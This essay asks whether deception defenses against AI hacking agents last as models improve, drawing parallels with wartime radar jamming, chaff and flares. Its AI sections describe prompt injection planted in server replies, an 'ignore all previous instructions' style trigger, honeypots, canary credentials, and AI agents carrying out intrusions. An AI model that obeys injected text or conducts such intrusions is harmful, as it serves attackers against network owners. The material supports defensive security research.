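# Do Defenses That Exploit an AI Attacker's Weaknesses Last as the Attacker Improves?

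## Defenses aimed at an attacker's perception, and the argument that they wear out

Most defenses against computer intruders block them, for example by requiring a password or patching a hole in a program. Other defenses interfere with what an attacker perceives. A defender can plant a fake password file, hide misleading text in a web page that a hacking program will read, or, on a battlefield, paint a vehicle so that a camera's software misidentifies it. Interest in such deception has grown since 2024, because programs built on large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) can now carry out intrusions with little human help but sometimes badly misjudge their surroundings. AI models improve quickly, though, and a trick that depends on one model's poor judgment may fail against its successor. The question is which of these defenses will keep working as attackers improve.

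Air forces have faced a version of this question since the Second World War. In December 1972, American heavy bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong for eleven days. Radar-guided SA-2 missiles ringed Hanoi. American aircraft jammed the radars, and crews known as Wild Weasels hunted the missile batteries by picking up their radar signals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* (1987), the missile crews adapted by firing in the general direction of an aircraft and switching on the tracking radar only at the last moment to correct the missile's course. The batteries and the Weasels each won some of these encounters.

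Prinos, Brush and Denton, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai, gave 21 language models the kind of listings an intruder collects while scouting a network, with bait among the entries, and had each model mark what it would attack. One piece of bait was a file called passwords.txt. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, quotes a model that called the file "an obvious honeypot" (a trap for intruders) because real users do not name files so conspicuously, then marked it for attack anyway. Models that voiced such suspicions marked the bait for attack 73 percent of the time. The models were only answering a questionnaire, so the figure may not carry over to a live intrusion.

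The missile crews changed their routine when they saw what the other side was doing, but the model wrote down the right answer and did not change its behavior. A large part of the open question is whether later models will behave more like the crews.

### Radar, jamming and decoys

A radar transmits a short pulse of radio energy and detects the echo from an object. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so if the echo arrives after a delay t, the object is at a distance R = ct/2, where the division by two allows for the trip out and back. An echo that arrives after 200 microseconds comes from 30 kilometers away. The antenna concentrates the pulse into a narrow beam, and the echo is strongest when the beam points at the object, which gives the bearing. A tracking radar keeps its beam on one aircraft and repeatedly measures its position, so that a battery can steer a missile toward it.

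Radar detects an aircraft by its faint echo. In noise jamming, the aircraft transmits static on the radar's own frequency to hide that echo. Jamming works best at long range. The pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. The jammer's signal travels only one way, so its strength falls with the square. If the aircraft carries its own jammer, the ratio of noise to echo therefore grows with the square of the distance, and is four times as high at 60 kilometers as at 30. As the aircraft approaches, the ratio falls until the radar can detect the echo through the noise, at what engineers call the burn-through range.

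Deceptive jamming needs less power and more knowledge of the radar. The aircraft picks up the pulse and sends back an altered copy. If the radar accepts a copy that arrives 10 microseconds late, the aircraft appears 1.5 kilometers beyond its true position.

Decoys present a sensor with false targets. Chaff, which British bomber crews first dropped in 1943 under the code name Window, is a cloud of foil strips that reflects radio waves much as an aircraft does. Flares are decoys for missiles that home on heat. When a heat-seeking SA-7 rose toward an American gunship over Vietnam in 1972, a crewman fired a signal pistol out of the rear door, and the missile swung toward the flare. Jamming, chaff and flares are countermeasures, which degrade or mislead the other side's perception. A change the other side makes to restore its perception is a counter-adaptation, which engineers call a counter-countermeasure.

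### Attacking agents, prompt injection and honeypots

An attacking agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out an intrusion using tools. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe its work as a loop. The model uses what it knows about the target to pick an action, such as scanning a machine for open network connections. Software around the model carries out the action, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time or steps.

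A defender can influence an attacking agent through the web pages the agent fetches from its target, because the agent has to feed those pages to its model and the defender controls them. Pasquini and colleagues represent the agent as a function A that takes an objective, the current state of the environment and the step number, and returns an action that moves the environment to its next state: A(obj, envₜ, t) → envₜ₊₁. The defender has no access to the model or the objective, but can replace envₜ with a doctored version, and all of the agent's later choices then start from that version.

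Prompt injection is the best-known way to exploit this. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An injected passage usually combines an order in plain language with a trigger, such as a demand to ignore all previous instructions, that gets the model to treat the order as binding. People usually worry about criminals using prompt injection against AI assistants, but Pasquini and colleagues used it against AI attackers. Their system, Mantis, runs a fake file server that lets anyone log in anonymously. After a login, the server adds an instruction to its reply, formatted so that a human operator's screen does not show it. The instruction can send the attacking agent into a loop of pointless steps or get it to open its own machine to the defender.

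A server like that is also a honeypot, a fake system with no legitimate use that defenders run to attract and record intruders. A canary credential applies the same idea to a single password or key, which is fake and raises an alarm when used. Ghifiardi (2026) reasons in *Optional Traps* that legitimate users never touch a fake asset, so any touch is a strong signal of an intruder.

In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a live case in which it had disguised one of its many decoy sensors as a server that offers tools to AI models. One of the tools appeared to hand out cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI agent chose that tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions and had tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. The agent went on to perform 94 actions without a syntax error,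 and AWS observed all of them.

Planted files and most honeypots are static traps, set up beforehand and unchanged during an attack. An adaptive decoy grows during the attack. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model writes new fake files and database records whenever the agent looks somewhere the decoy does not yet cover. A separate program checks each addition against everything the agent has already found, so that the fake machine does not contradict itself.

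### Deceiver and observer

The words "attacker" and "defender" are confusing when comparing the air war with the AI experiments. Over Hanoi, the attacking aircraft jammed the defenders' radar, whereas in a computer network the defender sets traps for the attacker's model to read. A finding that "the attacker adapts" would therefore refer to the side doing the jamming in the air war, but to the side being deceived in the AI experiments.

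This section calls a side the deceiver if its measure exploits a flaw or limit in the other side's perception, whether it is attacking or defending. The observer is the side whose sensor, operator or AI model the measure exploits. A bomber jamming a radar and a company using a honeypot against a hacking agent are both deceivers, and the radar crew and the hacking agent are the observers.

Which side is the deceiver and which is the observer depends on the measure, and the roles could switch in the middle of a fight. The SA-2's radar gave off a telltale signal just before a launch, and the American Weasel aircrews watched for it. The missile crews learned to transmit the signal without launching, which made them the deceivers and the aircrews the observers for as long as the trick worked.

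### Four effects of a defense

A defense aimed at an attacker's perception can do four things: prevent the attack from succeeding, divert the attacker's effort onto something worthless, delay the attack or make it require more resources, and detect that an attack is under way. A single measure may do one or several of these, and a headline success rate seldom shows which.

Ghifiardi separated preventing from detecting with a small experiment. A language model attacked a mock records service that leaked a real key, and it stole the records in 20 of 20 sessions. Closing the leak, a form of hardening (removing the real weakness), brought that to 0 of 20. Closing the leak and planting a canary credential in its place also gave 0 of 20, so the canary prevented no additional thefts. In 19 of those 20 sessions, though, the canary exposed the agent and the system cut it off. The attacker was a very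 small model working on a single target, so these rates are a poor guide to stronger attackers. The comparison is still the right one, and making it requires a hardened-only condition.

A defense that diverts an attack can appear to have prevented it. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) put lures around web applications and sent every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy. They tested this defense with ARTEX, an attack framework that intruders had already used against real organizations. With the lures in place, the real applications survived every valid run, but in about half of them ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy. Any request that reached the real application before the system had identified the attacker would still have been dangerous.

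A defense can delay an attacker without stopping it. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), a report by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, describes a trap that drew agents into decrypting files in stages. The trap raised the model GLM's average time to its first objective from 4.0 minutes to 31.2, but GLM still reached an objective in all ten runs.

The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. One Weasel pilot recalled having two missiles to cover five missile sites for twenty minutes. His task was to keep the batteries occupied until the bombers had passed, so a battery that recovered in the twenty-first minute was too late to threaten them. Similarly, delaying an attacker helps a network defender very little unless someone is ready to act on the alarm.

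### The argument for erosion

People who work with these measures often expect them to decay. Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that countermeasures "tend to be perishable once the enemy has seen them used", which is why crews keep their best tricks hidden until a telling moment. Wang and colleagues argue that advanced agents come to recognize static traps and go around them. Tracebit expects its own published research to end up in the training data of future models. Spelled out, the argument that a particular defense will wear out has four premises:

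1. The observer notices the deception.
2. The observer can repair the flaw at an acceptable cost.
3. The repair comes faster than the deceiver can replace the trick.
4. Once the observer has made the repair, no useful residual effect remains.

If all four hold, the defense ends up worthless. A defense lasts when at least one of them fails.

The noticing in the first premise may be done by an operator who spots something odd on a screen, an engineer who works it out later from recordings, or an agent that remarks on it in its reasoning. Outside knowledge can help. The test agent in *Rouxii* (2026) carries a list of clues that give honeypots away, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that the agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases with the list and 19 percent without it. An attacker that notices a trap may still not avoid it, since the model that called passwords.txt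 a honeypot attacked it anyway.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of weakness the deceiver exploits. A repairable flaw is one the observer can remove without giving up anything it needs for its task. Obeying stray instructions in a web page looks like such a flaw, since an agent needs the information on the page but not the instructions. An unavoidable dependence is something the observer must do or rely on to do the task. For example, a radar has to receive echoes, and an intruder who finds a password usually has to try it to learn whether it works.

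Someone other than the attacker may also repair the weakness. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist prompt injection. Those developers have ordinary customers to protect, and an attacker who uses the same model benefits from the repair without doing the work.

The third premise compares how fast the attacker and the defender adapt, and either can be the slower one. The warning sets in American aircraft of the 1980s identified a radar by matching its signal against a stored library, and updating the library took long enough that the Air Force wanted to be able to do it in the field. An adaptive decoy is meant to adapt faster than the attacker within a single attack, by changing the trick before the agent has finished examining the last version.

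In the fourth premise, a residual effect is whatever the countermeasure still achieves after the observer has adapted, including the resources and time the observer must spend. An agent that inspects every credential for signs of a trap may avoid the canary, but the inspection takes time and computing. Whether that is useful depends on which of the four effects the deceiver wanted. For example, a decoy that no longer diverts anyone may still set off an alarm.

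Defenses built on these premises also differ in how long they last. A defense that works because nobody has noticed it ends when somebody does. One that works because its owner keeps replacing the trick lasts as long as the owner keeps doing so, and Tracebit warns its customers that this work "will never be finished". A defense that exploits a dependence the attacker cannot avoid needs neither secrecy nor constant replacement, so it matters a good deal whether a given weakness really is unavoidable.

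## Whether the observer notices: radio beams and Window, 1940 to 1944

The argument that a defense wears out begins with the observer noticing the deception, and two campaigns of the Second World War suggest that this is harder than it sounds. In 1940 and 1941 German bombers flew to British cities along radio beams, and the British jammed the beams. From July 1943 British bombers dropped Window, the foil strips now called chaff, to confuse German radar. Some crews and operators noticed a countermeasure and then did what the deceiver wanted. Others overlooked a trick for months or tried to escape jamming that did not exist.

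### Knickebein and the fear of the beam

In 1940 bomber crews had no dependable way to find a city in the dark. To guide its crews, the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had Knickebein, a system developed from a landing aid for airliners. Alfred Price, a historian and former RAF electronics officer, described it in a 2003 paper for the Royal Air Force Historical Society. A ground station sent out two narrow, slightly overlapping beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other Morse dashes. Where the beams overlapped, the dots and dashes interlocked into a steady tone. This lane was 0.3 degrees wide, or about two kilometers across at the system's longest range of 400 kilometers. A pilot who heard dots or dashes turned until he heard the tone, and then followed it. A second station laid another lane across the first, and the crew dropped their bombs where the two met.

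The crew steered by what they heard, so they were the observers and the British were the deceivers. The NSA's short account *Beams from Germany* traces the British investigation to a German message of June 5, 1940 that mentioned Knickebein and the town of Kleve. An RAF aircraft picked up the beams later that month, and a new jamming unit, No. 80 Wing, soon began work. Its first jammers were converted hospital diathermy sets, which normally warm a patient's tissue with radio waves. A purpose-built jammer called Aspirin followed.

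Aspirin broadcast Morse dashes on the beam's frequency, not synchronized with the German ones. A pilot in the dash zone would turn toward the lane as usual, but would keep hearing dashes after reaching it. In the dot zone he would hear dots and dashes together and no clear tone.

The British thought this worked very well. Sholto Douglas, who commanded the RAF's fighters, credited No. 80 Wing with deflecting "a great number of enemy bombers" in a dispatch printed in The Gazette. The RAF's commissioned history, reproduced on ibiblio, describes how the British also retransmitted the German signals, which became known as "bending the beam". Price rejected the story that the RAF bent beams on purpose. Several of the German airmen told him that they could usually hear the beam through the jamming without much trouble. Their account is consistent with the physics, because Knickebein's signal travelled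 only one way to the bomber, while a radar signal has to go out and return as an echo. Aspirin also spread its 500 watts in every direction, while the German station put the same power through an aerial 96 meters wide that concentrated it on the target.

The German crews gave up the beams anyway. The jamming proved that the British knew where the beams were, and the crews feared that night fighters would fly along them and shoot down the bombers. The RAF had tried this a few times and failed, but most crews still refused to fly in the beams over enemy territory.

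Aspirin therefore worked because the observers noticed it, and a jammer that nobody heard would have achieved less. A better receiver would not have helped the crews, who could already hear the beam but had lost confidence in using it. Price relied on what a few men recalled decades later, so nobody can say how many crews left the beam for this reason. But if he is right, Douglas may have been correct that the jamming deflected bombers but wrong about how it did so.

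### X-Gerät and the spoof beams

One German unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had a more accurate system called X-Gerät, which used a higher frequency. One beam led to the target, and three more crossed it at points short of the target. The crew used a clock to time the flight between the last two crossings and so measure their ground speed, and the equipment then released the bombs automatically at the computed point. The unit's job was to mark targets with fire for the bombers behind it.

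The British also built a jammer against X-Gerät, called Bromide, which transmitted dashes at about 100 watts. On the night of November 14, 1940, thirteen of the unit's aircraft led the attack on Coventry, which killed more than 500 people. A Bromide jammer along their route had no effect because its designers had given its dashes the 1,500-hertz tone of Knickebein. X-Gerät used 2,000 hertz, so the filters in the German receivers could separate the two. Intelligence officers then found the mistake by examining a captured receiver, and engineers corrected the jammers at top priority. Kampfgruppe 100 never again led a raid that did such concentrated damage, which British intelligence attributed to the corrected jammer.

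Price had written the same thing before he went to a reunion of the unit. There, half a dozen former radio operators tried to remember the British dashes. They recalled buzzing, stray music and engine noise, but no dashes. Hubert Langerfeld, who had been responsible for setting up the beams, explained that the Germans had expected jamming, so before a raid they switched on spoof beams early and made a show of tuning them. The real beams usually came on only a few minutes before the first bombers reached the target.

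While this worked, the Germans were the deceivers and the British listeners were the observers. No. 80 Wing eventually found out. In the unit's own raid reports, though, Price found only four cases of effective jamming: one in December 1940, one in March 1941 and two in May 1941. The reports are better evidence than the reunion because the crews made them at the time and had no reason to hide interference.

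To explain why no other city suffered like Coventry, Price pointed to the conditions that night. The sky was clear and the moon full, and some men in the units following Kampfgruppe 100 thought they could have found the city without marking. Coventry had many old timbered buildings and weak gun defenses. Kampfgruppe 100 usually had about ten aircraft available and marked targets with two-pound incendiaries that fell inaccurately. It lost experienced crews through 1941, and in June most of the German bomber force left for the Soviet Union. British intelligence had seen the raids become less effective after the repair to Bromide and assumed the repair was the cause.

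### Window over Hamburg

By 1943 the British were sending the bombers, and German radar crews were the observers. Goebel (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Against The Axis (1)*, describes a German defensive line divided into boxes, each 43 kilometers wide and 34 deep. A long-range radar called Freya gave warning. One large Würzburg radar then tracked a bomber while another tracked a German night fighter. A controller talked the fighter pilot toward the bomber until the fighter's own radar, the Lichtenstein, picked it up. Smaller Würzburgs directed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns, or flak.

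The Würzburg worked at a wavelength of 53.5 centimeters and the Lichtenstein at 61. A metal strip about half a wavelength long resonates with the incoming wave and sends back a strong echo for its size. O'Dell points out in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute* that strips of a single length, about 27 centimeters, would therefore degrade both radars. A bundle of 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber to a Würzburg operator.

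Both sides had known about this technique for some time but held it back. According to *The Radar Eye Blinded* (Kuehl, 1992), Germany had also banned further work on it and so had no countermeasure ready. On the night of July 24, 1943, 746 bombers heading for Hamburg each began dropping a bundle a minute. Price calculated that they looked like 11,000 aircraft on radar, which implies that each bundle gave a usable echo for about 15 minutes. Searchlights moved aimlessly, and gunners stopped aiming at particular aircraft and fired shells across the sky. British listeners heard German controllers who sounded close to panic.

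Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, had been losing about 5 percent of its aircraft per raid. At that rate, a crew had roughly one chance in five of surviving a standard tour of thirty operations, whereas it would have had nearly two in three at the loss rate of the first Hamburg raid. The table combines figures from O'Dell with those Jack Furner, a wartime navigator, gave the Royal Air Force Historical Society.

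| Raids | Aircraft lost | Loss rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1943, before Window | | about 5% | |
| Hamburg, July 24 | 12 | 1.5% | first use of Window |
| Hamburg, July 27 | 17 | 2.2% | |
| Hamburg, July 29 | 27 | 3.6% | |
| Hamburg, August 2 | | 4.1% | violent thunderstorm |
| Peenemünde, August 17 | 40 of about 600 | about 7% | moonlight |
| Berlin, November 1943 to March 1944 | about 600 in 10,000 sorties | about 6% | long flight over Germany |

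Window's declining effectiveness does not explain all the differences in the column. Hamburg lies near the coast, while Berlin lies far inland, so the fighters had much more time to find a bomber on its way there. The RAF attacked Peenemünde, the German rocket research station, on a moonlit night in order to see the target, and the moon also helped German pilots see the bombers. Weather lowered some of the losses. O'Dell counted nine raids during the winter with losses under 5 percent, and on four of them bad weather had kept many night fighters on the ground.

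Comparing raids on the same target is safer. Bomber Command lost 7.2 percent of its aircraft in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather in July 1942, nearly five times the rate on the first night of Window, although its tactics had also improved in the year between. The first three Hamburg raids of 1943 took place within a week, and losses rose from 12 aircraft to 17 and then 27. The rise from 12 to 17 might be luck, but the rise from 12 to 27 probably is not, so the Germans appear to have begun to recover within days.

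Averages over many raids smooth out some of these accidents. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives a loss rate on major German targets of 4.9 percent for the three months before Window. The rate then fell to 2.9 percent until August 16 (the site prints this figure without its decimal point), rose to 4.6 percent for the rest of the year and reached 5.5 percent from January to March 1944. The large initial drop lasted about three and a half weeks.

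### How the Germans recovered

The quickest German answer was to stop depending on radar. In a method called Wild Boar, pilots of single-engined day fighters waited over the target city and looked for bombers against the searchlights, flares and fires below. The Germans had largely prepared this method already. Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed it to Hermann Goering, the Luftwaffe's commander, on June 27, four weeks before Hamburg, as another Weapons and Warfare article relates. After Hamburg the crews from the old boxes had to join in. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* includes an account by a radar operator from one of these crews, who went to Berlin reluctantly. His crew saw about twenty bombers in a short time, and he insisted that radar had nothing to do with their success. However, the single-engined fighters had no instruments for blind flying.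 Many crashed on landing, and a pilot who could find no gap in the cloud had to bail out.

The longer-lasting method, Tame Boar, sent twin-engined fighters into the bomber stream along its whole route. Window hid the individual bombers, but it helped Tame Boar because its cloud of echoes let ground stations see where the stream was going. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position to every fighter, and each crew then hunted for itself. The old boxes had favored a few experienced crews, who took the best positions, whereas Tame Boar used the entire force. Some German veterans later argued that Window had done them more good than harm in the long run.

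Radar operators also learned to tell strips from aircraft by speed. A bomber flies at several hundred kilometers an hour, while a cloud of foil soon slows to the speed of the wind. Engineers modified the Würzburg in ways that helped pick out the faster echoes, an early form of Doppler filtering.

The main repair for the fighters was a new radar, the SN-2, which worked at a wavelength of around four meters. A strip has to be about two meters long to resonate at that wavelength, so the Hamburg strips, about a seventh of that length, barely disturbed it. German engineers had begun work on the set before Hamburg, choosing the longer wavelength to gain range. Window made the work urgent, and most night fighters carried an SN-2 by early 1944. The SN-2 also shared its band with the Freya, so the British aircrews who listened for new German radars took months to realize it was there.

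Other German receivers detected the bombers' own radar transmissions rather than echoes, so Window did not work against them. Naxos picked up H2S, the radar British navigators used to map the ground, and Flensburg picked up Monica, a small radar in the bomber's tail that was meant to warn of fighters.

### What Window still achieved

Bomber Command still considered Window useful in early 1944, although its loss rate was 5.5 percent, higher than before Window. It dropped the strips on every operation until the end of the war, and factories made a billion a month in several sizes to match different radars.

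Flak was the main reason, because the guns and searchlights still relied on the Würzburg, and the German repairs to it were only partly successful. Kuehl judged that the night flak never recovered from Hamburg. O'Dell found that the number of bombers lost to flak barely increased in late 1943, even though the Germans had doubled the number of heavy batteries and the RAF was flying more sorties. Night fighters were shooting down nearly three bombers for every one that flak did.

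The losses on March 24, 1944, gave some idea of how much Window was still protecting bombers. A gale scattered the strips and the bombers, and radar-guided flak accounted for 50 of the 72 aircraft lost. Window's absence cannot explain all 50, because the wind also carried bombers out of the protection of the bomber stream. The Canadian history reports something similar from a raid on Berlin the previous August, when stragglers outside the cloud of strips suffered most.

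Window was also used as a decoy. Jamming aircraft from the special unit No. 100 Group flew in two lines and dropped a bundle every two seconds, so that 24 aircraft looked like about 500. By then the Germans knew about Window, and the British planned around that knowledge. On August 17, 1944, a false raid toward Kiel drew up a large force of night fighters. The next night the real force flew over much the same area to Bremen, and the German controllers ignored it, believing it was another false raid. In March 1945, Lancasters on their way to bomb an oil refinery at Hemmingstedt dropped Window to make their attack look like another false raid, and only one was shot down.

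Once German controllers had learned that a cloud of echoes might contain no bombers, they could no longer trust the echoes from a real raid. In combat reports from the late summer of 1944 onward, some night-fighter crews said they had not bothered to switch on their radar because they expected to see nothing. Something similar had happened to the bomber crews using the Knickebein beams. In both cases, the crews lost the use of a sensor because they knew about the countermeasure.

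### Conspicuous success and mistaken judgments

The most obvious losses provoked the fastest changes. After Coventry, the British examined a captured receiver, and Hamburg ended the German system of boxes. When Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft on the way to and from Nuremberg on March 30, 1944, the RAF let night fighters with its newest radars fly over enemy territory, which it had refused to do until then. The Germans had most of their technical answers under way before Hamburg, but Window disrupted their radar and also discredited Josef Kammhuber, the general who had built the boxes and insisted on tight control from the ground. Some officers had already doubted his methods, and after Hamburg they got their way.

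Quieter measures lasted longer. The spoof beams kept British jammers busy on the wrong signals for some time. German fighters used Flensburg to home on Monica, a device meant to protect RAF bombers, until a German crew made a compass error in 1944 and landed an intact Flensburg set in Suffolk. The RAF then promptly removed Monica from its bombers. These are only a few cases, and they may make quiet measures look more durable than they were, since a measure that failed without anybody noticing would leave little for historians to find. Still, it is plausible that quiet measures last longer, because an observer can blame a few extra losses on the weather or bad luck, but not the overnight collapse of its whole defense.

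Observers also made the opposite mistake and detected countermeasures that were not there. By late summer 1944, interference on an older British night-fighter radar had become so bad over enemy territory that the RAF was convinced the Germans were jamming it and retuned every set in No. 100 Group to another frequency. This did not help, because the Germans had not been jamming it. British jamming crews made a similar mistake when V-2 rockets began to fall on England. They flew sorties to jam the rockets' radio guidance, and lost aircraft doing so, before discovering that the rockets had no radio control.

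Measuring the effect of a countermeasure that does exist is not much easier, because the effect is losses that did not happen. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, saw loss rates drop sharply as each new device came in and rise again as the Germans countered it, but he declined to estimate how many bombers the devices had saved. From September 1944 he could not separate the effect of jamming from that of the Allied advance, which was overrunning the German defenses at the same time. Price estimated that jamming saved about a thousand heavy bombers over the whole war, but warned that no one can say for certain which aircraft would have been shot down without it.

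## Whether the flaw can be repaired: radar, chaff and heat-seeking missiles

Both sides in the night-bombing war eventually noticed most of what the other was doing, but this helped only where they could change something in response. German night fighters switched to the SN-2 radar, whose longer wavelength made the chaff used at Hamburg ineffective, but the radars that aimed the guns never fully recovered. After 1945, engineers kept meeting the same problem in radars and missiles. They removed some weaknesses almost completely and only moved others. One weakness, a radar's need to receive an echo, has remained through every change of design.

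### Conical scan and monopulse

When an aircraft drifts away from the center of a tracking radar's beam, its echo weakens. One weak echo is not enough to determine which way the aircraft has moved. Conical scan, the standard method of the 1950s, solves this by using a motor to swing the beam in a small circle around the direction the antenna points. An aircraft at the center of the circle returns a steady echo. If the aircraft is a little above center, the echo peaks each time the beam passes the top of the circle, and the radar tilts the antenna upward until the echo is steady again.

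The pulses that strike the aircraft rise and fall in the same rhythm, which jammers could exploit. *A Deception Repeater for Conical-Scan Automatic Tracking Radars* (Brandenburg, 1956) described a device from the US Naval Research Laboratory that measured the rhythm and sent back amplified pulses only while the incoming ones were weak. The radar then received its strongest signal when the beam was pointing away from the aircraft, and it steered the antenna the wrong way.

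The laboratory tested the repeater on Chesapeake Bay in 1955 against a radar whose beam circled 24 times a second. With the repeater on a small boat more than 5,000 yards (4.6 kilometers) away, the antenna generally pointed away from the boat within about two seconds. The crew could not find the boat again, even by steering manually, until the repeater was switched off. On a jet fighter, the repeater pulled the antenna three to five degrees off target when switched on after tracking had begun. Brandenburg calculated that the false signal had to be about seven times as strong as the true echo. On the boat it was about 160 times as strong, which helps explain why the radar failed so quickly.

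Radar designers could hide the rhythm by transmitting a steady beam and swinging only the receiving antenna. The patent *Apparatus for eliminating amplitude modulation interference in conically scanning radars* describes this as the usual arrangement. A jammer then has to guess the rate. Brandenburg had tried something similar by sweeping the false rhythm slowly from 20 to 30 cycles per second, and it had a serious effect only within about one cycle per second of the correct rate. If the rate rises by half a cycle per second every second, the sweep takes 20 seconds and is close enough to the correct rate for about four of them, so the radar tracks normally for the rest. Hiding the rhythm made the deception intermittent but did not remove the weakness, because a jammer that hit on the right rate could still break the lock.

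Monopulse radar removed it. A monopulse radar receives each echo in several overlapping beams at the same moment and compares them. Suppose that an echo of strength a arrives in two beams whose sensitivities in that direction are g₁ and g₂. The beams give outputs of ag₁ and ag₂, and the radar divides their difference by their sum:

(ag₁ − ag₂) / (ag₁ + ag₂) = (g₁ − g₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

Because the strength a cancels, a jammer can vary its signal from one pulse to the next without changing the measured direction. The training text *Monopulse Scanning* describes this instantaneous measurement as an important advantage over conical scan. The advantage holds even without a jammer, because an aircraft's echo flickers naturally as it turns, and this flicker also disturbs a conical-scan radar. Designers therefore had a reason to adopt monopulse even if nobody tried to deceive their radars.

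Monopulse also made some jamming useful to the radar. An aircraft that transmits noise is a strong radio source, and a monopulse radar can measure its direction as easily as that of an echo. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the newer Soviet missile radars of the 1980s used an ordinary jammer's signal as additional information.

Jammers can still mislead monopulse radars about a target's direction, using a technique called cross-eye. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countermeasures*, a chapter from a naval weapons course, describes an aircraft carrying linked transponders at two widely separated points, such as the wingtips. Each transponder picks up the radar's pulse and triggers the other to send a copy, with one copy reversed in phase. A radar determines the direction of a source from the angle at which the wave front arrives. The two copies together tilt the wave front,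 so the antenna moves the wrong way. According to du Plessis's *A Comprehensive Investigation of Retrodirective Cross-Eye Jamming*, the technique's main benefit is that it affects monopulse trackers, which are largely immune to other jamming.

Cross-eye jamming is much harder to carry out than the 1955 trick. The two copies nearly cancel each other at the radar, so the jammer has to make them very strong to outweigh the aircraft's own echo. The apparent shift also depends on the distance between the transponders, which a fighter's short wings limit. Pieterse (2022), in *The Practical Implementation of a Retrodirective Cross-Eye Jammer by Using Software-Defined Radio*, still counted only a few methods that could deceive a radar-guided missile about its target's angle. Monopulse radar stopped an easy method of deception but remained vulnerable to a difficult one, because every radar has to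 infer direction from the wave that reaches it.

### Chaff and the Doppler effect

A small weight of chaff can produce a large radar echo. Against a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimeters, the strips are about 1.5 centimeters long, and according to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, a tenth of a pound (45 grams) is enough to match a large bomber's echo.

German operators had already learned to pick out Window by how quickly it slowed to the speed of the wind. Later radars measured speed automatically through the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of a wave that reflects off a moving object. The shift is f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed at which the object approaches the radar and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, an aircraft approaching at 250 meters a second shifts the echo by about 16,700 cycles a second. Chaff drifting toward the radar in a wind of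 10 meters a second shifts it by about 670. A filter that rejects small shifts therefore removes most of the chaff and keeps the aircraft.

As with monopulse, the repair had another purpose. Designers wanted Doppler radars to find low-flying aircraft against the echo of the ground, which does not move, and the filter that removes the ground's echo also removes the echo from chaff.

A jammer can deceive a Doppler radar despite the filter. It receives the radar's signal and returns it with a false shift, which it changes gradually until the radar is following a speed at which no aircraft is flying. This requires an electronic device that can imitate the frequency precisely, which foil cannot do.

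The filter that helps radars tell aircraft from chaff also doesn't help much when the target is a ship. A ship may move at 10 or 15 meters a second, about as fast as the chaff around it. The Federation of American Scientists chapter calls chaff particularly effective for ships. A crew can fire a few chaff rockets so that the ship and the chaff merge into one large echo, and a missile that aims at the middle of that echo may pass harmlessly through the cloud.

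### Flares and successive heat-seeking missiles

An aircraft's hot engines give off a great deal of infrared light, which a heat-seeking missile detects. The missile emits no radar beam that could warn the aircraft. The first sign of danger may be the flash of the launch (White, 2012, *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures*).

Early heat-seeking missiles measured brightness in a single band of wavelengths and steered toward the strongest source, so a flare brighter than the engine drew them away. Shoulder-fired missiles like the SA-7 found the target's direction by spinning, which made the light from the target pulse in a pattern. This gave them a weakness much like that of conical-scan radar, because an aircraft could mislead them with a lamp that flashed at nearly the same rate.

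*History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* lists several ways a seeker can reject flares. Unlike an engine, a flare reaches full brightness abruptly, so a seeker can recognize it by the sudden rise. A flare also slows down after leaving the aircraft, and a seeker with a narrow field of view can reject it because its direction changes at a different rate from the aircraft's. Air & Space's *Infrared Countermeasures* quotes a marketing director at the manufacturer Northrop Grumman who compared such a seeker's view to "looking through a soda straw". Designers can defeat these tests with flares that brighten more slowly or fly beside the aircraft, but such flares are more complicated to make.

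Two-band seekers used the fact that hotter objects give off a larger share of their light at short wavelengths. If an engine part is at 900 kelvin and a burning flare is at 2,000 kelvin, to use round figures for illustration, Planck's law implies that the engine part is only about 0.6 times as bright at 2 micrometers as at 4, while the flare is about 4.5 times as bright. A seeker that divides one measurement by the other can tell them apart however large the flare is, because a larger flare raises both measurements by the same factor. The strength of the false signal cancels, as it does when monopulse radar measures direction.

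Decoy designers countered two-band seekers by changing the temperature at which decoys burn. Pyrophoric decoys contain thin pieces of metal that glow when they meet the air, and they can give off infrared light much like an aircraft's. *History of the Electro Optical Guided Missiles* concludes that a two-band seeker cannot distinguish them from aircraft. A monopulse radar is harder to counter because a jammer on an aircraft cannot easily change the direction its signal comes from, whereas a chemist can change how hot a decoy burns.

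Imaging seekers then used shape to tell aircraft from decoys. They form a picture of the scene with an array of detectors, and a glowing cloud of metal does not look like an airframe. Barone (2026), in *Northrop Grumman's CIRCM and the evolution of IR countermeasures*, says current imaging seekers can tell an aircraft's outline from any decoy. That is probably too strong for long distances. A 15-meter aircraft 15 kilometers away spans only a thousandth of a radian. If each detector covers half that angle, the aircraft's light falls on about two detectors, too few to make out any shape.

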